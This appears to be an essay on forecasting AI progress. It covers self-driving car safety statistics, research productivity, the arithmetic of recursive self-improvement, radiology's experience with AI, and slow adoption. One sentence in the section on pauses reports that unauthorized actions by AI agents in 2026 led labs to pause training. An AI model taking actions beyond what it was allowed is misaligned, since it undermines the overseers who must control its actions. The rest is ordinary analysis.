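It takes an enormous amount of driving to show that a car is safe, because people crash so rarely. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car is just as dangerous as that, its chance of covering m miles without a death is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−1.09 × m / 100 million)

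This falls to 5% when m is 275 million. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, that would take about twelve and a half years. Proving that the cars were 20% better would take billions of miles. Software changes make this harder, because miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

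Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only about 4 million miles. Waymo passed that distance long ago. Its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Earlier, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

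Waymo's staff took part in both studies, so independent evidence would be valuable. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles were generally less likely to crash than the human-driven ones, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The data combined vehicles from many companies, so these figures may not apply to Waymo.

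There is much less evidence on deaths. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel, less than half of RAND's 275 million. They had also been involved in fatal crashes, though not necessarily at fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man. If even one such death counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

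Waymo's record also depends on where it chooses to drive. Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Waymo can avoid roads it considers too risky, which someone driving home from work often can't do.

### The night the traffic lights went out

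On 20 December 2025, a power cut spread across San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Local rules require drivers to treat a dark junction as if it had a stop sign at every entrance, and Waymo had designed its cars to do the same. But as a precaution, the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm from the camera images that it was safe to go.

In a statement three days later, which Brooks quotes, Waymo said its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day itself. But the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Cars blocked junctions while they waited, and the company eventually suspended its service and had the cars pull over.

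Such a system can overload quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute, about eight people can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the company needs 100 people. Even if it had hired 20, more than twice as many as it normally needed, it would fall behind.

Ordinary drivers' failures don't accumulate in this way. Some drivers would also hesitate at a dark junction, but each would decide what to do without waiting for help from a shared support team. Waymo's cars share the same software and support staff, so an event that is rare for the city can affect the entire fleet within hours. RAND's calculation doesn't capture this risk, because it treats every mile as a separate test. A fleet could drive 275 million ordinary miles without revealing what it would do in an earthquake, when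 the mobile network might fail too.

Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can improve every car, whereas human drivers each have to learn separately. After the power cut, Waymo began an update that tells its cars when there is an outage, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Brooks is less reassured, and compares the requests for confirmation to a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it had so many cars on the road.

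### Late, or not what was promised?

Brooks argues that companies promised cars that would drive themselves, and that Waymo only appears to have delivered them. In *House Cleaning*, he describes three groups of people who help the cars with things a taxi driver does alone. One group answers calls from passengers. Another can send a car instructions, such as to ignore a missing green light or to turn left instead of right. The third group is gig workers, who are paid around $20 a time to do things by hand, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. They find the cars through an app called Honk.

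The forecasts can also reasonably be seen as wrong only about timing. A passenger in Phoenix can now cross the city in a car with nobody in the driver's seat, which is roughly what Brin said ordinary people would be able to do by 2017. The first public service began in 2020, three years later than he expected. The helpers Brooks describes advise the car or deal with its doors, while the software steers, brakes and makes nearly all the decisions.

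Brooks's own record as a forecaster depends on the same definition. In 2018 he predicted that, before 2032, no large American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. That prediction still holds only if Waymo's use of remote help means its taxis don't count as driverless.

For passengers, "late" seems the better description, because the cars do what people wanted from them. For anyone who used the old forecasts to predict when taxi companies would stop needing people, Brooks is closer to the truth. He expects that how often people have to step in will determine whether the business makes a profit. If one helper can look after 50 cars, people do very little of the taxi driver's work, but if one can look after only two, much of that work has moved to an office.

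## Rising difficulty, scarce inputs and self-improvement

In the invented example of a self-driving car, each tenfold reduction in failures took far more testing than the last. Research on intelligence may get harder in a similar way. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued this in 2011 and called the effect the "complexity brake".

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves were responding to Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They thought faster computers wouldn't be enough, because writing the software would first require a scientific understanding of how people think. *The Complexity Brake*, a later blog post, quotes their reason for expecting that understanding to take a long time. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has shaped each circuit in the brain for its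 own job. The closer scientists look, the more variation they find, so every advance adds to what they have to explain. One reader of the post objected that science can also simplify, since the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton.

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen didn't seem to have read his book. He also made better arguments, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes at length. One was that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's connections one by one, a point Erdil later made about evolution. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times, and learning must supply the rest.

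That is a good answer to the claim that evolution refined every circuit individually, but a short design can still produce something very hard to understand. The code that trains a language model, for example, is fairly short, but researchers still can't explain most of what the trained network does.

But they didn't need to explain it to build it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to human-level software in Allen's argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Language models have made a lot of progress by something like the third route. So the complexity brake argument seems to have been wrong about what AI researchers would have to understand, but their research might still get harder for other reasons.

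Kurzweil also defended extrapolating progress by comparing research to a gas. Physicists can't predict the path of one molecule, but they can predict the pressure of the gas very accurately. He argued that individual research projects are likewise unpredictable while the overall trend is steady. But gas molecules keep moving on their own, whereas a research trend continues only if people keep paying for the research, and they may have to pay more each year.

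### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is the best-known steady trend in computing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated how much research it took to maintain. They used a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Chip density grew by about 35% a year (compounded continuously) for nearly half a century. But each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, fell by about 6.8% a year. A logarithmic chart of chip density would have shown a straight line, but not the growing number of researchers needed to extend it.

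Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine. Research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in the growth rate.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, the next one adds over 30 million times as many transistors per chip as the first did. If 18 times as many researchers achieve that, each adds nearly two million times as many transistors as a researcher did in 1970. Whether ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends on the unit of measurement, as does whether progress is linear. The identity is still the right one for a forecaster extending an exponential trend, because she needs to know what the next doubling will require.

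If the chip industry had stopped hiring and research productivity had kept falling by 6.8% a year, the growth rate would have halved in about ten years, so a doubling would have taken four years instead of two. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so fast partly because research was expanding rapidly and using up the easier ideas. If each improvement makes the next one harder, slower progress also slows the decline in productivity, and the growth rate takes about 15 years to halve. In both cases growth slows gradually, and a forecaster might not notice for the first year or two.

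### What goes into AI progress

AI companies have expanded much faster than the chip industry did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that leading AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s. A company with 2,000 researchers that kept tripling that number every year would need more than four million after seven years.

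Bengio and colleagues divide the causes of progress into computing power, algorithms and data.

| Input | Recent growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times, with estimates up to 10 |
| Training data | 2.5 times |

The figure for computing power comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Algorithmic efficiency rises as the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so tripling each year means that a model needs a third of what it would have needed a year earlier. Researchers have to infer the efficiency figure, and companies have disclosed little about the computing power used for models released since 2024.

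"Effective compute" is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and at these rates it grows 15-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) deliberately uses a more cautious estimate of about 10-fold a year. Growth in data is already counted in computing power, because the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. If data grow 2.5-fold and models double in size, training takes five times as much computing power.

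Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. We can use this to calculate roughly what happens if one input slows. The last column below uses Naam's rule of thumb that a five-point gain doubles the 80% time horizon.

| Computing power | Algorithms | Effective compute | ECI points a year | 80% horizon doubles every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
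| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 18 | 3.4 months |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 13 | 4.6 months |
| 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 4.7 times | 10 | 6 months |
| No growth | 3 times | 3 times | 7 | 8.4 months |

The figure in the first row is somewhat higher than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures, so the comparison between rows matters more than the exact numbers. Halving the annual growth factor for computing power removes only one of nearly four doublings a year, so progress slows by about a quarter. Even if training runs stopped growing, as long as algorithms kept improving as before, progress would continue at about 40% of its former pace.

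Better algorithms might not make up for slower growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares small models with and without the main innovations. Together, the innovations made these models only about 8 to 20 times more efficient, whereas a common estimate for the whole field is 22,000 times in a decade. Most of the gain at larger scales came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If new algorithms help mainly in larger models, slower growth in computing power will also slow algorithmic progress. The third row of the table assumes that both slow in the same proportion.

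Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. If computing power became scarce, they might look for different algorithms. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale.

A shortage of data would also make computing power less useful. In the earlier example using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, making both the model and its data ten times larger cut the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. Using the same computing power for a model 100 times larger, with no new data, would cut it only to 1.87, about half the improvement. But the formula covers only learning to predict text. In later training, developers also use checkable problems, and AI systems can help write more of them.

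### Chips, electricity and money

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs is growing about 5-fold, so those runs must be taking up a larger share of the world's chips each year. If a run used 1% of the total and its share doubled annually, it would use 64% after six years and couldn't double again. The second row of the table shows what happens if growth in training compute slows to the pace of chip sales.

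Companies can postpone this to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. OpenAI could shift more computing to training, but researchers use experiments to find better algorithms.

Chip supply was still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters. It also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. A forecast based only on raw computing power would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

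The supply of electricity and land depends partly on local politics. According to The Economist, whose figures Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have fallen through over three years. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* summarizes a study of whether computing power, electricity and data could keep growing at their current rates until 2030. The study found that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned it.

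Money is a more basic limit. A $10 billion budget that triples every year would pass $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, in under nine years. Spending growth has to slow long before that, although cheaper chips can keep computing power growing faster than spending.

AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's have grown even faster, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors finance most of the spending based on what they expect. Forecasts can therefore affect the trend they describe. If investors start to expect a plateau, they may stop paying for the computing power that would have prevented it.

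### When progress pays for more progress

All the examples of a changing trend so far have depended on people supplying more researchers, chips or money. AI systems now do some AI research, which could speed up progress. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. But if research gets harder fast enough, each new machine will produce a smaller improvement than the last.

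The condition is easiest to see with a single number:

r = further gain in capability / gain that made it possible

If r is 0.5, a gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. The loop doubles the original gain and then fades out. In general, when r is below 1, the loop multiplies the original gain by 1/(1 − r), so an r of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If r is exactly 1, each gain produces another of the same size, and progress sustains itself. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

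*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) obtains a number of this kind by comparing the strength of feedback with the growing difficulty of research. According to the paper, r can exceed 1 before anybody sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast while r is below 1. Neither a straight trend line nor a steep one therefore shows whether there is a self-sustaining loop.

To estimate r for AI, Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three parts. With rounded units, their condition is:

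r = a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, b is the percentage gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained from a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

They set a to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c to 0.065, based on the relationship between computing power and ECI scores. The product then exceeds 1 if b is above about 15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

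To see whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives an r of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, and they think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

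Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, which implies an r of 0.1 to 0.2. The model can produce a similar range with less generous assumptions. A programmer who works four times as fast doesn't make research four times as productive, because experiments also need computing power. If staff account for a third of research effort, r falls from about 0.6 to 0.2. If AI also makes them only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, r falls further, to about 0.1.

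Both estimates of r are below 1, but their effects differ greatly. At 0.6, the loop eventually multiplies the effect of outside inputs by 2.5, while at 0.1 to 0.2 it adds only about 10–25%. Naam also argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. Limits on hiring support his argument, because once a company can no longer triple its staff each year, automated researchers have to make up the difference before they can speed up progress.

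### The case for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is less secure than it looks from the gap between the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, while research effort triples, *a* is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit from each point may have risen during that time. If research productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first eight points and to four times its original level over the next eight, the return would have been 5% per point in the first half and 13% in the second, close to the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

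AI's contribution appears to be growing. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices with those Claude would have made. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very small, but a company short of computing power would have little reason to give agents more of it unless they were useful.

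Money creates another loop, because better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, the strengths of the loops add up, so an r of 0.6 from research and 0.4 from spending would together be enough. Loops that run through the wider economy are slower than those within a research team.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. Even if such a system is built, r could still be below 1, because each improvement can be harder than the last even when AI does all the research. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave 8%.

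### A loop that speeds up and stops

Self-sustaining progress can also stop, because the feedback loop can weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50%. Progress would surge and then stall until AI or people improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Forecasters would predict an explosion if they fitted a curve during the spurt and a plateau if they fitted it afterwards.

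They also think AI is more likely to speed up its own progress on narrow, easily checked tasks than on all tasks at once. Algorithms might then improve very quickly while the model's ability to run a hotel's front desk improved no faster than before.

The gains could still spread to other tasks. While trying to raise a benchmark score, such a system might discover how to make models learn from very few examples and update their weights during use, and both abilities would also help with front-desk work.

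## Unintended consequences and slow adoption

Even if an AI system could run a hotel's front desk, we couldn't predict from that alone how many receptionists would lose their jobs. Hotels might dismiss them, use the savings to open more branches, or keep them because guests like talking to a person. AI's effects on society depend on these reactions as well as on what it can do, and some people react to forecasts before the technology arrives.

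### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The sociologist Robert Merton asked in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) why deliberate actions so often have effects that nobody intended. Sometimes people know too little, or care so much about one result that they ignore the others. They also tend to assume that what worked before will work again, without checking whether circumstances have changed. People who extend a trend without asking what caused it make much the same mistake.

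Merton added a cause found only in human affairs, which is that people may respond to a public forecast in ways that make it false. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated while workers grew poorer. Merton argued that the prediction encouraged workers to organize, and that their unions then slowed the trend Marx had described.

A forecast can also help make itself true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), Merton described depositors who hear that a sound bank is about to fail and cause it to fail by rushing to withdraw their money. Forecasts can affect AI trends in a similar way, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. For decades, chip companies used Moore's law as a timetable for their own research, which helped to keep it true.

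### "Stop training radiologists now"

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 Hinton said he had been talking only about image analysis.

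The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would learn to read scans from his advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but whether the advice was sound also depended on matters outside it, such as insurance and what radiologists' work involves.

The prediction was fairly accurate. CheXNet, a neural network released in 2017, was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,400 medical devices that use AI. Around three-quarters of them were for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. But most radiology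 models detect a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT. Mousa reports that about 60% of these models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans.

Hospitals ignored Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which was fortunate for patients. American training posts in radiology rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. If hospitals had offered none for five years after Hinton's talk, the country would have lost more than 5,000 trainees, compared with about 38,000 practising radiologists. Training often takes five or six years, so hospitals couldn't have replaced them quickly.

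Employers now struggle to find enough radiologists. In May 2026 a recruitment platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in the United States, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

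The shortage has bigger causes than AI. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and radiologists are leaving the workforce faster. The American College of Radiology reports that 2.5% left in 2022, up from 1.1% in 2014. A shortage also doesn't guarantee jobs. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reports that 36% of radiology departments in Britain's health service had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19% the year before, even though patients were waiting for diagnoses.

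Hinton's forecast may have contributed to the shortage that now makes it look wrong, as Merton would have expected. The radiologist Tonie Reincke told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement might put medical students off. In 2026 American programmes offered 1,478 posts, 5% more than the year before, but had fewer applicants, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), though a single year's drop can have many causes.

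### Why radiologists stayed busy

In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on things like supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the time they need to read a scan and everything else took as long as before, each case would require 82% as much work. But caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so radiologists would still have 2.5% more work than in 2018 (0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025).

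One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read images. If reading takes up 90% of their time, the same calculation gives 0.55 × 1.25, or 0.69. Hospitals would then need almost a third fewer of these radiologists.

AI that works well in one hospital may also do worse in another. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different scanners and record data differently, which is another case of distribution shift. Of the 2024 models whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had results from only one hospital. Models can also miss context, and a radiologist told Mousa about one that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

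Breast screening had already shown that early results can mislead. Software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) did well in trials in the 1990s, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer.

Even accurate software faces legal and financial obstacles. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance schemes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm many patients. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few products that can work without a doctor. It has to reject unclear photographs and refer those patients to a specialist.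 Its maker compensates clinics for the software's mistakes if they used it as directed.

Some people think AI could already do much more than the rules allow. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him but argues that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale.

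This dispute affects what other workers can learn from radiology. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job looked especially exposed to AI, so its survival should reassure everyone else. But their job may have survived because of rules about who can sign a report, and programmers have no such protection.

### A trial with 105,934 women

The strongest evidence that AI can help in real clinics comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, AI sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers. The researchers excluded 19 women, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according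 to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The aim was to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the interval's upper end of 18% is just within that limit.

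Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. In earlier results from the same trial, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

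A 44% cut in readings is close to the most this design could achieve. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so readings could fall by half at most. In the United States, only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so clinics there can't make the same cut unless AI reads some mammograms alone.

### When cheaper scans mean higher spending

Savings can also lead to more scans. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power worth using for more purposes. Economists call this a rebound effect.

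Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 scans a year at $200 each and spends $200,000. If the cost per scan falls by half and the volume triples, the hospital performs 3,000 scans at $100 each and spends $300,000:

new spending / old spending = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Spending rises by half, although each scan costs half as much. If the volume only doubled, spending would stay the same.

A rebound of this kind seems to have followed the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. For patients discharged from emergency departments, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors had once reserved whole-body CT scans for exceptional cases, but began to order them routinely for injuries. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans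 rose by 60%. Mousa reports that the switch led to no layoffs of radiologists.

The time each scan takes affects jobs more than its cost does. If AI halved the total work per scan, hospitals would need twice as many scans to keep every radiologist busy, and growth of 25% in about seven years is far short of that. So the rebound is only part of the explanation. AI also hasn't yet saved radiologists much time. Jeff Chang, a doctor who co-founded Rad AI, says the company's software saves them almost an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. That would be about 11% of a nine-hour shift.

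AI can also create work. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón says that software often flags a nipple on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour. He thinks AI currently causes more work than it saves.

### The ironies of automation

Automation also changes the work that people still do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers in places like chemical plants automate the parts they understand well and leave operators with whatever they couldn't automate. The operators must handle the hardest situations with less practice than before, because they no longer do the routine work that kept up their skills. Between emergencies, they watch a machine that rarely goes wrong, which people find hard to concentrate on for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful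 automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

Chang used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If AI read them first and got one in 200 wrong, he would have to spot about one mistake per shift among nearly 200 correct results. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz describes much the same task in El Espectador's article. He adds that doctors already ignore about half of the automatic warnings in patients' electronic records.

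Doctors can also trust software too much. In a 2004 experiment, breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was largest when the software had missed the cancer, since many doctors seemed to take the lack of a prompt to mean the film was clear.

There is some evidence that doctors lose skills as well. An analysis of 43 trials found that doctors detect more polyps during a colonoscopy when AI assists them. But *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there got used to working with it. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This wasn't a randomized trial,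 so other changes may have contributed.

Beginners may never learn the skills. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warns that AI may be taking over the routine work that newcomers to medical imaging once learned from. The San Francisco Bay Area already has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than Jones would expect for its size, and about 600 of the 2,920 it has are 55 or older. If a hospital stops giving beginners simple cases, it may not notice the lack of trained replacements until its experienced staff retire.

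### Pauses and missing points

People's reactions can also change the pace of AI progress. In 2026, unauthorized actions by AI agents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training, and led OpenAI to shelve a planned release. Nobody could have predicted these decisions by extrapolating from earlier models.

A short pause in AI development may have little effect on a forecast. If time horizons double every four months, a two-month pause in all development leaves the best model's horizon at about 71% of the forecast, and every later milestone arrives two months late. The doubling time changes only if something also alters the pace of later development, for example if companies permanently use more of their computing power for safety tests.

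Charts of AI progress usually plot models by release date, so they omit models that a company has built but decided not to release. A forecaster might mistake the resulting gap for a plateau, even though the company already has a more capable model.

A warning about AI is hard to judge afterwards if people acted on it. Suppose researchers warn that AI agents will cause serious harm, and companies respond by restricting the agents. If the harm never happens, the warning will look like a false alarm, even though the restrictions may have prevented the harm.

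### Does it take fifty years?

In August 2026 Brooks set out four time scales for new technologies.

| Stage | Time it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New research idea | 10–20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first models in 1943 to success at labelling images in 2012 |
| Hype | No fixed figure, but often very fast | AI agents, which went from no advertisements on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025 to being on most of them |
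| Deployment at scale | Typically 20 years or more, even for software | Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in the home, air transport and container shipping |

He expects hardware to take longer than software and notes that Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco.

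Brooks gives no source for the 50-year figure and doesn't define "reshape". His own examples suggest the figure is too high. Container shipping began in 1956, and by the early 1980s ports in most countries could handle containers. Electricity was slower. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and electric motors didn't provide half of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920.

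The economic historian Paul David explained part of that delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first used one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which many did only in the 1920s.

Generative AI has spread much faster than electricity, at least as measured by how many people have tried it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 39% of working-age Americans used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers reached 20% after three. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always mistakenly think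 their own time is different, but these figures support the reader as far as first use is concerned.

Changing how people work takes longer. According to AuntMinnie, roughly half of American radiologists use AI a decade after Hinton's talk. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had started to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Productivity gains also vary widely. Anthropic's staff estimate a fourfold gain, while the radiologists who use Chang's software gain roughly a tenth. Large gains in one kind of work can have a small effect on the whole economy if other work doesn't speed up. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only articles and buildings. If each takes half of all working time and AI makes writing 100 times as fast, the economy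 can produce only about twice as much of both, because construction takes as long as before.

That essay, from 2023, quotes a claim that engineers had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers. Waymo's driverless cars have since made that claim out of date. The arithmetic is still correct, but AI that also sped up construction would remove the bottleneck.

Official statistics may also miss the early benefits. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out that companies first have to train staff and redesign their work around a new technology. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly don't count the result as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

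Suppose a hotel chain has 100 staff who look after 1,000 guests a day. In the first year of a new AI system, ten of them spend their time reorganizing the work, and the other 90 look after 900 guests. Measured productivity falls by 10%. Two years later, all 100 are looking after guests again and can handle 1,200 a day. The real improvement is 20%, but anyone who measures from the first year will see a rise of 33% and may expect growth to continue at that rate.

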